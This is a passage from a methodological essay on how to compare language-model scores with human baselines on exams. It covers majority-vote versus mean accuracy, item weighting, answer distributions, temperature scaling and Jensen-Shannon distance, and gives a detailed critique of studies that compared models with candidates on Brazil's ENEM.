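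Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because the workers had only brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. On the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, their workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study, who also voted on each answer, scored 71.3. More training would probably have raised the human score. But the published score of 87.1 is probably too high as an estimate of what a single worker with the same brief training would score, because a vote of five people who are usually right corrects many individual slips.

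Later benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, also used majority votes. *CLUE* (2020), a Chinese counterpart, followed SuperGLUE's procedure for training annotators, who first labelled 30 to 50 practice items and discussed their mistakes with each other. They then labelled 100 test items per task, and the majority answer became the human answer.

MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of language models, has two human scores that are 55 points apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Workers without special training recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right. Random guessing gives 25%, so if the workers guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 13% of the answers.

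The other figure, 89.8%, is an estimate for experts. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of real test takers at the 95th percentile where they could find it, and otherwise made what they call an educated guess. For the US medical licensing exams, accuracy at the 95th percentile was about 87%. The overall figure describes a panel that sends its best-suited member to each subject rather than any one person, because the candidate at the 95th percentile in medicine is not the one at the 95th percentile in law. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, nine points above the crowd workers and 46 below the estimated experts. A headline that gave only one of these comparisons would have been accurate but misleading.

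Researchers who use the mean still have to decide whose answers to average. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares models and people at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Local student annotators got 80.8% right, online workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5%, and other online workers got 69.0%. A model that got 75% right would score above both groups of online workers but below the students.

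### Equal weight for items or for subjects

When a test covers several subjects, the researcher must also decide whether to weight every item equally, which makes longer subjects count for more, or to average within each subject and then weight the subjects equally. The choice hardly matters for ENEM because its four sections are almost the same length. Group I's collective score is 47.3% with items weighted equally and 46.6% with sections weighted equally.

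It matters more for TMMLU+. Tam and colleagues average the questions within each subject, then the subjects within each of four broad categories, and finally the four categories. Humanities has 1,763 of the 20,118 test questions, or less than 9%, but a quarter of the weight. It is also where Qwen-72B was furthest behind people:

| Category | People | Qwen-72B | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
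| STEM | 62.9% | 63.9% | 17% |
| Social sciences | 72.1% | 69.9% | 30% |
| Humanities | 69.5% | 52.1% | 9% |
| Other | 68.5% | 60.6% | 44% |

If the four categories are weighted equally, people lead by 6.6 points. (The published overall score for Qwen-72B, 62.1%, is half a point higher than the average of its four category scores.) If the categories are weighted by their share of the questions, people lead by 5.5 points. The second figure is approximate because the shares are based on all 66 subjects, while the human answers cover only 44.

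People outscored BigBird on GLUE because Nangia and Bowman gave each of the nine tasks the same weight. People led by 3.2 points overall, but by 30.8 points on WNLI, which has only 147 test examples. BigBird led by an average of about 0.3 points on the other eight tasks.

The right weighting depends on the purpose. Weighting items equally gives the chance of a right answer on an item drawn at random from the test. Weighting subjects equally makes more sense when the number of items per subject depends only on which old exams were available. Either way, the human and model scores must use the same weights, or part of the gap between them will come from the difference in weighting.

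### Choosing items by human success

The human score also depends on how the designers selected the items, and it rises if they drop items that people got wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to trace this effect. The Google benchmark tests whether leading models are reliable on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people independently answered each of the 315 original questions, with no aids except pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Of the 1,260 answers, 80.3% were correct, a mean accuracy that the paper calls single-rater accuracy.

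They then kept only the questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, which left 251. An audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and similar faults removed another 115. On the remaining 136 questions, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%.

The published percentages imply that all four people were right on 159 of the 251 questions and three of the four on the other 92. That makes 912 correct answers out of 1,004, which is already 90.8%. The whole rise of ten points therefore came from selecting questions by human success, and the audit did not change the human score. The rise is even larger by strict majority, which requires at least three of the four people to be right. By that measure, the group scored 79.7% on the original questions and necessarily 100% on the ones that remained.

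Kelly and colleagues had a good reason to filter the questions, since they wanted tasks that people find easy. But 90.8% is probably higher than new people would score on the same 136 questions, because a question is more likely to pass the filter when its four raters happen to do well, and the baseline uses those same raters' answers. Suppose that 75% of all people can answer a certain question. The chance that at least three of four people get it right is 74%, and when they do, the average share correct among the four is 86%. Asking four new people about each surviving question would remove this bias.

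The designers also kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, which makes the test harder for those models and for others with similar weaknesses. Even so, the five best models in the final evaluation, most of them released after the data was collected, averaged between 96% and 98%. Their scores cover the original questions and three reworded variants of each, while people saw only the originals.

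Sorting questions by human success after the test has a similar effect. Tam and colleagues called a TMMLU+ question hard if no more than 25% of people had answered it correctly, and found that Qwen-72B outperformed people on the hard questions in every category. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average, which by definition is at least as well as people did on this set. The finding would mean more if the questions had been sorted by another group's answers, or by a model's failures as well.

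To find out whether unclear instructions had held people back, Nangia and Bowman also compared scores on only the GLUE examples where all five workers agreed. The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5. BERT's gain, though smaller, suggests that these examples were somewhat easier for everyone, but a set chosen for human agreement will tend to favour people over a model.

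### Matching the human score to the model's score

A model also has more than one possible score, because it can answer the same item differently on different attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues took GPT-3's highest-probability option as its answer. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each prompt and used the share that were correct.

Plurality accuracy scores the answer people chose most often, so it corresponds to scoring the model's single most likely answer. Both ignore how far that answer leads the others. Mean accuracy corresponds to the model's average score over repeated samples, since both measure the share of answers that are correct.

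Comparing a model's top answers with the human mean can show a gap where none exists. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the answer distribution of the first invented cohort, giving the five correct answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. If it always gives its most likely answer, it scores 60%. The cohort's mean is 41%, so the model seems 19 points better than the people it copies. On the hard set, a perfect copy would score 20% against a mean of 31% and seem 11 points worse. Comparing the model's sampled average with the human mean, or its top answers with the plurality score, gives a gap of zero in both cases.

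To find out whether a model that gives its top answer will get more questions right than a typical candidate, a researcher should compare it with the human mean rather than plurality accuracy, because each candidate gives one answer per item and cannot pool answers with the others. In the first example, the model would get more questions right than a typical candidate. But its 19-point lead does not show that its answer distribution favours the correct options more than the cohort's does. To test that, the researcher needs matching summaries of the model's and the cohort's answers.

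## What is a language model's answer distribution?

A language model is a single system, so to compare the share of answers each option gets with a cohort's, a researcher has to either use the probabilities the model computes for the options or ask it the same question many times and count the answers.

### Reading the letter probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add to 1. If the prompt asks for a letter only, the researcher can take the probabilities for the first token of the reply and pick out those of the option letters. On the Lebanon item, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

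| First token | Probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| A: exiled | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| B: stateless (key) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C: fugitives | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| D: refugees | 0.14 | 0.175 |
| E: clandestine | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | – |

The probabilities of the five letters add up to 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 makes them add up to 1. Säuberli and colleagues got the same effect by applying softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, to the letters' logits alone.

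Locatelli and colleagues used this method for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They requested one token of output and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They dropped any of the five that were not option letters and redistributed the probability among the valid answers. If the top five in the example were B, D, A and the words "The" and "Answer", options C and E would be missing and presumably count as zero. That hardly affects the model's score, but it loses information about the less popular distractors.

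Rescaling also hides how likely the model was to answer with a letter. If the letters had a total probability of only 0.02, the rescaled column could look the same, even though the model would almost never reply with a letter. In a 2024 paper cited by Säuberli and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reported that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. Researchers should therefore check the total before rescaling.

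### Counting repeated answers

Locatelli and colleagues could not read the probabilities of MariTalk, a Brazilian model trained on Portuguese text, so they sampled 100 answers to each item. They counted replies without a final choice as unanswered, much like a question a candidate leaves blank. If 78 replies are B, 16 are D, 4 are A and 2 have no final choice, the distribution is 0.78 for B, 0.16 for D, 0.04 for A and 0.02 for blank. Dropping the invalid tokens removed any blank share from the GPT models' distributions.

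With 100 sampled answers, the estimate of 0.78 has a standard error of about four percentage points, and an option with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing. Sampling more answers reduces the error but takes more computation. As the sample grows, the proportion of answers for each option approaches its rescaled probability only if the model answers with a single letter and draws it in proportion to those probabilities.

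### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends on what they wrote. The probability of answer *a* to item *q* is then a sum over all the chains *r* that the model might produce:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Suppose that 80% of the chains of reasoning on the Lebanon item conclude "stateless" (B) and 20% conclude "refugees" (D), and that after each chain the model gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. A researcher who reads the letter probabilities after one chain will see 0.99 for B or 0.99 for D, depending on the run, but the model's overall probability for B is about 0.79. To estimate that, the researcher has to sample many complete replies, each with new reasoning, and count the final letters. Taking 100 samples for each of the 184 valid items of ENEM 2022 would require 18,400 replies.

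Reading the model's first token, with no reasoning before it, measures how the model answers without working through the question. This is a poor match for a candidate who had three minutes to work out the answer on paper, especially in Mathematics.

Researchers also have fewer methods to choose from than in 2024, because developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface, have restricted the settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can request token probabilities or adjust settings such as temperature only with reasoning switched off. They can switch it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

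In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended. Google also ignores temperature settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to reject them in later generations. It also no longer lets users write the start of the model's reply, so a researcher cannot supply "The answer is" to make the next token a letter.

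Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and that sampling settings can cause an error on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic had already blocked non-default sampling settings on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of Vietnam's exams, four of the five closed models accepted only the default sampling settings.

Researchers can still give such a model the same item repeatedly at its default settings. To get full probabilities, they need open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All 18 models that Säuberli and colleagues tested were open-weight.

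### Correcting for the order of the options

A model's answer can change when the same options appear in a different order. If it tends to prefer the letter A, for instance, it will look better on items whose key happens to be A. Säuberli and colleagues corrected for this by asking each four-option item four times and rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. They then averaged the probabilities for each option. Here is an invented case in which X is the key:

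| Order of options | Letter of the key | Probability of the key |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | B | 0.50 |
| X, Y, Z, W | A | 0.70 |
| Y, Z, W, X | D | 0.35 |
| Z, W, X, Y | C | 0.45 |

The average is 0.50. A researcher who had tried only the second order would have reported 0.70.

Trying every order would take 24 prompts for four options and 120 for five. Säuberli and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that rotation removes the bias almost as well as trying every order. But rotation changes the options' positions more than it changes which options are next to each other. In the table, Y comes directly after X in three of the four orders, so if X looks better when it comes just before Y, most of that effect remains.

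The average can also hide how the model answered. A model that always picks the first option and a model that assigns equal probability to all four every time both average 0.25 for each option. Researchers can tell them apart only by looking at the four results before averaging.

The correction applies only to the model. If all the candidates saw the options in the same order, as they probably did in ENEM, the human shares still reflect any preference they had for certain positions.

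### Temperature scaling

Säuberli and colleagues found that most of their models, especially the largest, put nearly all the probability on one option, whereas human answers were more spread out. They used temperature scaling to reduce the difference. It divides every logit *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion to probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, and a lower one concentrates it on the most likely option. Setting *T* = 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 have square roots of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. These add to 1.6, so the new probabilities are about 0.56, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06.

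If the leading option is correct, the model's top answer is still correct, but the expected score of a randomly sampled answer to this item has dropped from 0.81 to 0.56. The temperature therefore affects a model's average score on sampled answers, but not the score of its top answers or the ranking of the options. If people's favourite distractor is the one with a probability of 0.01, no temperature can put it ahead of the other two distractors.

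Säuberli and colleagues chose the *T* that minimised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distributions and the human ones. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and equals zero when they are identical. They fitted a separate temperature for each model on each group of items, such as one subject at one school grade, because different people had answered each group.

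They call the results an upper bound because they fitted *T* to the human answers on the same items they used for the evaluation. A single number fitted to dozens of items probably can't reflect much of what is peculiar to any one of them, but it can reflect how spread out that cohort's answers were. A test designer who wants to predict the answers to new items would not have this information. Fitting *T* on half of the items and evaluating on the other half would be a fairer test, and fitting it on a different cohort would be stricter still.

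### One uncertain system and many different people

A cohort's answer shares and a model's answer probabilities describe different things, even when the numbers are identical. In the invented cohort for the Lebanon item, 270 people (27%) chose "refugees", and each of them may have been sure of the answer. A model that gives "refugees" a probability of 0.27 is a single system that would choose that option in about 27% of runs.

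A group's answer distribution cannot show how sure each person was. If half the group chooses the correct answer, that half may know it and the other half may be sure of a wrong one, or everyone may be undecided between two options. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish these cases, but exam candidates answer each question only once.

Answer sheets sampled from a model can match a cohort's answer distribution on every item and still have a different spread of total scores. Among the ENEM 2023 candidates whom Moraes and colleagues counted, the mean was about 15 correct Mathematics answers out of 45. Suppose a model reproduced the cohort's answer distribution on every item exactly, and a researcher sampled complete answer sheets from it, drawing each answer independently. The sheets would also average about 15 correct answers, but their standard deviation would be at most √(45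 × ⅓ × ⅔), or about 3.2 items, and no more than about 8% of them would have 20 or more correct answers. Roughly a quarter of the real candidates did that well. Someone who is good at mathematics tends to do well on many items at once, and independent draws do not have this pattern.

Säuberli and colleagues treat a model as a sample of test takers when they compare its probabilities with item facility, and as one imaginary person of average ability when they use IRT. They also describe others' attempts to simulate a group of test takers. Lalor and colleagues, and Byrd and Srivastava, used many models trained on reduced or partly corrupted data to imitate test takers of different abilities. Lu and Wang prompted a single model to play several students.

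### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The Jensen-Shannon distance can summarise in one number how far a model's answers are from a cohort's. Locatelli and colleagues used it for ENEM, averaging it over the items, and chose it because it is symmetric and always finite. KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped, and it can be infinite if one of them gives zero probability to an option that the other includes.

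The calculation first averages the two distributions, P and Q, option by option to get a midpoint M. It then measures how far each is from M:

KL(P, M) = Σ P(a) × log₂[P(a)/M(a)]

JS distance = √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)]

Options with a share of zero add nothing to the sum. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no option in common.

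If a respondent is certain of the key and a crowd is split, their answer distributions might be P = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with the key listed first. The midpoint is M = (0.75, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). KL(P, M) is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415, and KL(Q, M) is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.208. Their average is 0.311, and its square root is 0.56.

That looks like a large difference, but the respondent could be a model or any of the students who confidently chose the key. Here are the distances from the same crowd for other respondents:

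| Respondent | Distance from the crowd |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the crowd's distribution | 0 |
| Even spread over all five options | 0.29 |
| Certain of the key | 0.56 |
| Certain of the 20% distractor | 0.78 |
| Certain of a 10% distractor | 0.87 |

If everyone in the crowd was certain of the option they marked, their average distance from the crowd's answer distribution is 0.70 (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.87). A model that is certain of the key is closer, at 0.56, so its distance is no evidence that it answers unlike a human. A model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly is even closer, at 0.29. A researcher would have to compare a model's distance with those of individual candidates in the same cohort to find out whether it is unusual for a single test taker.

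## What did the comparison on Brazil's national exam find?

Locatelli and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk the 184 valid items of ENEM 2022. It was the latest edition with public candidate records when they started, and they avoided older ones because GPT-4 might have been trained on them. The questions were in Portuguese for all three models. The instruction to pick one option was in Portuguese for MariTalk and in English for the GPT models, whose accuracy was higher with the English instruction.

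The GPT models could return only one token, so they had to answer with a letter without writing any reasoning. It is less clear whether this limit applied to MariTalk. The paper lists a one-token limit for it too, but also describes replies that copied or rephrased an option, which would not normally fit in one token.

### Scores in the four sections

The last column below weights each section by its number of items:

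| Model | Languages | Humanities | Natural Sciences | Mathematics | All (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 87% | 58% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 71% | 23% | 68% |
| MariTalk | 82% | 95% | 72% | 29% | 70% |

MariTalk leads GPT-4 by about three questions overall, which is too few to rank the two models. The paper's introduction describes both GPT models as far superior in Natural Sciences, but in the paper's table MariTalk scores one point higher than GPT-4 and 14 points higher than GPT-3.5 in that subject.

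In Mathematics, GPT-4 got 10 of 44 items right (23%). Blind guessing would get 8.8 right on average, and at least 10 right more than a third of the time. Locatelli and colleagues attribute the low scores to language models' difficulty with multi-step reasoning. That may be part of the reason, but the one-token limit also stopped the GPT models from writing any steps. The paper cites Nunes and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on ENEM, especially when it reasoned step by step. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of what GPT-4 could do in Mathematics, even in 2024.

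The models' scores are best compared with those of the eight social groups, which are most likely collective scores obtained by vote and so comparable to a model's top answers. No model matched the same group across all four subjects. GPT-4 and MariTalk beat the richest group's scores in Humanities (88%) and Natural Sciences (60%). In Languages, GPT-3.5 tied with group III, the third poorest, and the other two models scored between groups V and VI. In Mathematics, GPT-4 scored below the poorest group (27%), and the other two models scored between the poorest and the second poorest (31%).

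### Distance from each social group

Locatelli and colleagues then calculated the average Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answer distributions and each group's. They plotted these distances but did not print the values. In Languages, Humanities and Natural Sciences, the distance shrank as the group's socioeconomic status rose, though the differences between neighbouring groups were not statistically significant. Mathematics did not follow this pattern. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest of the three models' to people's in every section, although it had the lowest overall score.

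They attribute GPT-3.5's result to its lower confidence. Its most likely answer had an average probability of 0.747 across the items, against 0.896 for GPT-4 and 0.833 for MariTalk. The share of people in a group who choose the same answer is almost never as high as the probability GPT-4 gives its top answer, so a model that spreads its probability more widely will look more like a group.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose that 50% of a weaker group choose the key, 20% choose one distractor and 10% choose each of the others. In a stronger group, 80% choose the key and 5% choose each distractor. Two invented models also favour the key, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.90, and divide the rest evenly among the distractors. The distances are:

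| Model's probability for the key | From the weaker group | From the stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The less confident model is closer to both groups, and both models are closer to the stronger group. Neither model has any social leaning, so differences in confidence and accuracy alone can reproduce two of the published patterns. This may also explain why Mathematics was different, since a model that is often wrong is no closer to a group that is more often right.

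GPT-4 was also overconfident. It gave its top answers an average probability of about 90%, but only 68% of them were right, a gap of 21 points. The gap for GPT-3.5 was about 12 points, which partly explains the results in which it comes out as the most human-like model.

### How much a model agrees with one candidate

A distance from a group's distribution cannot separate the group's wealth from its accuracy, since richer groups answer more items correctly. Locatelli and colleagues therefore went down to individual candidates and calculated an overlap for each one. For every item, they took the probability that the model gave to the option this person had marked, and then averaged those probabilities:

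O = [P(answer to item 1) + … + P(answer to item N)] / N

In an invented example, a candidate answers five items and gets three right. The model gives the three correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and gives the candidate's two wrong answers 0.15 and 0.05. The overlap is the average of these probabilities, 2.6/5 = 0.52. If the model answered each item once by sampling from its probabilities, it would match the candidate on 52% of them on average.

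They then fitted straight lines that predict a candidate's overlap with GPT-3.5:

| Predictors | Fitted line | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1003 + 0.6277 × accuracy | 0.889 |
| Status | 0.1642 + 0.0321 × status | 0.174 |
| Both | 0.1024 + 0.6300 × accuracy − 0.0006 × status | 0.889 |

Accuracy alone explains 88.9% of candidates' differences in overlap, and adding social status does not improve the fit. Status scores in the study's chart run from about 2 to 8. When status is considered alone, a six-point increase is associated with a 0.19 rise in overlap. After controlling for accuracy, the same increase is associated with a fall of less than 0.004, which is statistically significant only because the number of candidates is so large.

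The correlations in the published version are consistent with this. Locatelli and colleagues report 0.94 between overlap and accuracy, 0.44 between accuracy and status, and 0.41 between overlap and status. If status affected overlap only through accuracy, the correlation between overlap and status should be the product of the other two, and 0.94 × 0.44 is 0.41.

### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

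Most of this result follows from the way the overlap is defined. Let *c* be a candidate's accuracy. Let *K* be the average probability the model gives to the key on the items this person got right, and *W* the average probability it gives to the options the person chose on the other items. Then

O = c × K + (1 − c) × W = W + (K − W) × c

In the five-item case, *c* is 0.6, *K* is 0.8 and *W* is 0.1, which gives 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 again.

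If *K* and *W* are about the same for everybody, this is the equation of a straight line with intercept *W* and slope *K* − *W*. The fitted line for GPT-3.5 then implies that *W* is about 0.10 and *K* is about 0.73 (0.1003 + 0.6277). So GPT-3.5 gave a probability of about 0.73 to the key where a candidate was right, and about 0.10 to the candidate's choice where the candidate was wrong. The predicted overlap is 0.29 for someone with 30% correct and 0.54 for someone with 70% correct. Any model that puts more probability on the key than on people's wrong choices will agree more with people who are more often right.

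*K* and *W* cannot be exactly constant. The line predicts an overlap of 0.73 for a candidate who answered every item correctly, which would equal GPT-3.5's average probability for the key over the whole exam. But GPT-3.5's top answer was right on only 63% of the items. If it was equally confident when right and when wrong, that average could be at most 0.63 × 0.747 + 0.37 × 0.253, or 0.56. Greater confidence on the items it got right would raise the figure, but probably not to 0.73. *K* is probably higher for ordinary candidates because they tend to get the easier items right, and GPT-3.5 was also better at those, whereas a perfect candidate gets the hard items right too. The line fits most candidates well but probably overestimates the overlap for the highest scorers.

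For GPT-4, the equation with both predictors gives about 0.83 for *K* and 0.08 for *W*, ignoring the tiny term for status. The MariTalk equation looks wrong. Its printed constant is 0.0098, which implies that MariTalk gave people's wrong choices an average probability of only 1%. But MariTalk got about 30% of the items wrong, and spreading those errors evenly over four distractors would give each about 7%. The printed slope also puts *K* at 0.66, when it should be above MariTalk's average accuracy of 70%. A constant of 0.098 would fix both problems, so the decimal point was most likely misplaced.

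### Do the results rule out social bias?

Locatelli and colleagues call a model biased towards a group if its output resembles that group's behaviour more closely than other groups'. Taken literally, that definition makes the models biased towards richer candidates in three of the four sections, but the paper finds no significant bias because accuracy explains the resemblance. That reasoning seems right as far as it goes. A program that printed the official answer key would also be closest to the richest group, and it would be odd to call the key biased for that reason.

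But the same program exposes a weakness of the test. With *K* = 1 and *W* = 0, its overlap with any candidate equals that candidate's accuracy, so status explains none of the overlap beyond accuracy. The test could detect a model's social leanings only from which items it gets right and which wrong options it chooses. As models approach perfect scores, there is less of both to examine, and a model that got everything right would pass even if it showed social leanings in other uses.

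The three models made enough mistakes for the test to detect a difference between rich and poor candidates. Suppose a model gave an average probability of 0.15 to the richest candidates' wrong answers and 0.05 to the poorest candidates' wrong answers. Among candidates who got half of the items right, the richest would then have an overlap 0.05 higher than the poorest. The fitted difference is less than a tenth of that and in the opposite direction, so a large, consistent preference for the mistakes of rich candidates is very unlikely.

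Models could still have smaller or inconsistent preferences. A single coefficient for the whole exam can be near zero if a model favours richer candidates' answers on some items and poorer candidates' answers on others. The coefficient also combines bias with the effect of models and candidates being stronger in different subjects. Suppose two candidates each get 54 items right in Humanities and Mathematics together, one with 40 and 14, the other with 27 and 27. A model that gives the key a probability of 0.9 in Humanities and 0.3 in Mathematics would be expected to match 40.2 of the first candidate's right answers and 32.4 of the second's. If rich and poor candidates with the same total tend to be good at different subjects, the coefficient for status will reflect that difference, which could hide a bias in the other direction. Separate regressions for each section would help. A more direct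 test would use only the items that people got wrong and check whether the model's probabilities favour the distractors that rich or poor candidates prefer.

The status index also leaves out a good deal, since Locatelli and colleagues built it from parents' education and household goods such as computers, cars and refrigerators. The paper discusses inequality by race, gender and region, but its regressions test only socioeconomic status. Exam items have an official right answer, so they leave little room for the opinions and stereotypes that people usually worry about when they discuss bias in language models.

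### Do the models represent no group of people?

The paper's other main conclusion is that the models' outputs represent no group of humans, because their answers differ significantly from students' answers in every section. For the multiple-choice part, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with so many candidates, two neighbouring social groups would also differ significantly on most items. A statistically significant difference therefore doesn't show that a respondent is unusual.

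A large distance is not decisive either, because groups of people can also be far apart. In the invented example above, the two human groups are 0.28 apart, while the more confident model is only 0.12 from the stronger group. The paper doesn't report distances between its eight groups or between single candidates and their own group, so we can safely conclude only that none of the three models had the answer distribution of any of the eight groups, which would also be true of any single confident candidate.

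The differences were clearer in the essays. A simple classifier that looked only at which words each essay used could distinguish the human essays and those of each model with 98% accuracy, though there were only 61 human essays.

### Alvorada-Bench and its borrowed baseline

A year after that study appeared, results in Mathematics were very different. Godoy tested 20 models in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best on ENEM 2024, with every Languages item right and at least 94% in each of the other sections. Across all five entrance exams in the benchmark, o3 scored 93.8% in Mathematics, while the 20 models averaged 62.7%.

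Part of that gap comes from whether a model could reason before answering. Models such as o3 reason before they write their reply. Godoy also used a step-by-step prompt to try to elicit reasoning from the others, and found that the choice of prompt usually changed a model's accuracy by less than one point. But that prompt prohibited any text outside a short data record, and the first entry in the record was the answer. A model without built-in reasoning therefore had to choose its answer before writing any steps, much like GPT-4 in the earlier study. The small effect of prompts may reflect this format more than the value of step-by-step reasoning.

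Godoy presents the human scores as Brazilian students' results on ENEM 2024, but the paper's reference list shows that they come from Locatelli and colleagues, whose candidates took the 2022 exam.

A baseline moved in this way is accurate only if the new cohort would have scored the same on the new items, and both the candidates and the items change. In *Assessing DeepSeek-R1’s Performance on Brazil’s Defining National Education Benchmark*, Bender, Gomes and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions. A single answer from the model was right more than 98% of the time in Humanities in 2023 and 2024, but its Mathematics scores differed across the three years. Candidates' ability can't explain that variation, because the model was the same each time. Chance in the choice of items could account for some of it. For a model that gets 85% of such items right in the long run,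 the standard error on a 45-item section is about five percentage points.

The two sets of items also differ in kind. Locatelli and colleagues used the whole exam and described the images in words, while Godoy used a language model to find and remove items that depend on a graph, map or figure. The benchmark has 1,629 ENEM items for 2010 to 2024. The regular exams in those years had about 2,700, so around 40% are missing, many of them presumably for this reason. The 2022 baseline still includes people's answers to such items.

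In an invented example, 20 of 45 Mathematics items need a figure, and candidates get 25% of those right and 40% of the other 25. Their average over the whole section is (5 + 10)/45, or 33%. A model tested on the 25 text-only items should be compared with the 40%, and using the 33% instead would add seven points to its lead. If people found the items with figures easier, using the whole-section average would understate the model's lead.

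Removing these items probably raises the models' scores. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on written questions from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities, with captions in place of the images. On a scale of 0 to 10, the models scored an average of 0.54 points lower on questions with images. This is consistent with the same effect, although those exams are of a different kind and some of the gap may come from the topics that need images.

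The earlier study also gives no overall student score, only the eight group scores, and Godoy does not explain how one baseline was derived from them.

These caveats don't change the conclusion about o3. The richest group's highest score in any section was 90%, in Languages, where o3 got everything right. In Mathematics that group scored 68%, and the average candidate of 2023 got about a third of the items right. A change of year and a different mix of items could shift a baseline by several points, but are unlikely to shift it by 26.

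A better baseline would not be hard to get. Inep has published records for 2024, and a researcher could calculate the share of test-takers who answered each item correctly, then average those shares over only the items that the models answered. This doesn't require joining Inep's separate tables, as a comparison by social group would.

### The models of 2026

Results from 2026 confirm the high level but are harder to set against ENEM candidates. Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, tested models on multiple-choice questions from 13 Brazilian exams, including ENEM, the bar exam and exams for accountants and doctors. They report one score for all 13:

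| Model | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2, instant replies | 88.0% |
| Sabiá-4 | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% |

More reasoning added about five points to GPT-5.2's score and less than two to Gemini's. Sabiá-4, from Maritaca AI, the company that made MariTalk, did not yet have built-in reasoning. Laitz and colleagues used only exams held after Sabiá-4's training data cutoff, so that it could not have seen the questions. The report does not show that the exams were also new to the other models, which have their own cutoffs.

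An ENEM score cannot be calculated from the combined score without the results for each exam. No single group of candidates is a fair comparison for the combined score either, because different people sit the accountancy exam and ENEM. A model that gets 95% on the collection is doing well, but how far ahead it is of secondary-school candidates on ENEM items is unknown.

Santos and colleagues tested newer models. On the written questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 9.10 out of 10 and GPT-5.4 scored 8.92. Sabiá-4 marked the answers and was slightly more lenient than human markers. These scores are good evidence that the best models can do more than recognise a correct option, but they come without candidates' marks for comparison.

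The 2026 edition of ENEM has new questions. Terra's *Enem 2026* (2026) reported that the official answers were due on 18 November and the candidates' results in January, so researchers can score a model on the exam well before they can score the people who sat it. Candidates' answers take even longer to come out, since Inep released the full records of the 2023 exam only in April 2024. Until the 2026 records appear, anyone comparing a model's score on this exam with a human figure will have to use one from an earlier year, as Godoy did.

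## How is a model's score turned into a rank among human candidates?

If an exam authority publishes how many candidates received each mark, a researcher can mark a model's answers in the same way and calculate the percentage of candidates who scored lower. This is the model's percentile rank, so a model at the 77th percentile outscored 77% of candidates. The researcher has to use the official marking rule because two answer sheets with the same share of correct answers can earn different marks. This happens in Vietnam because of how the education ministry treats partly correct answers, and in Brazil because the exam authority, Inep, uses item response theory (IRT).

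### Vietnam's marking rule

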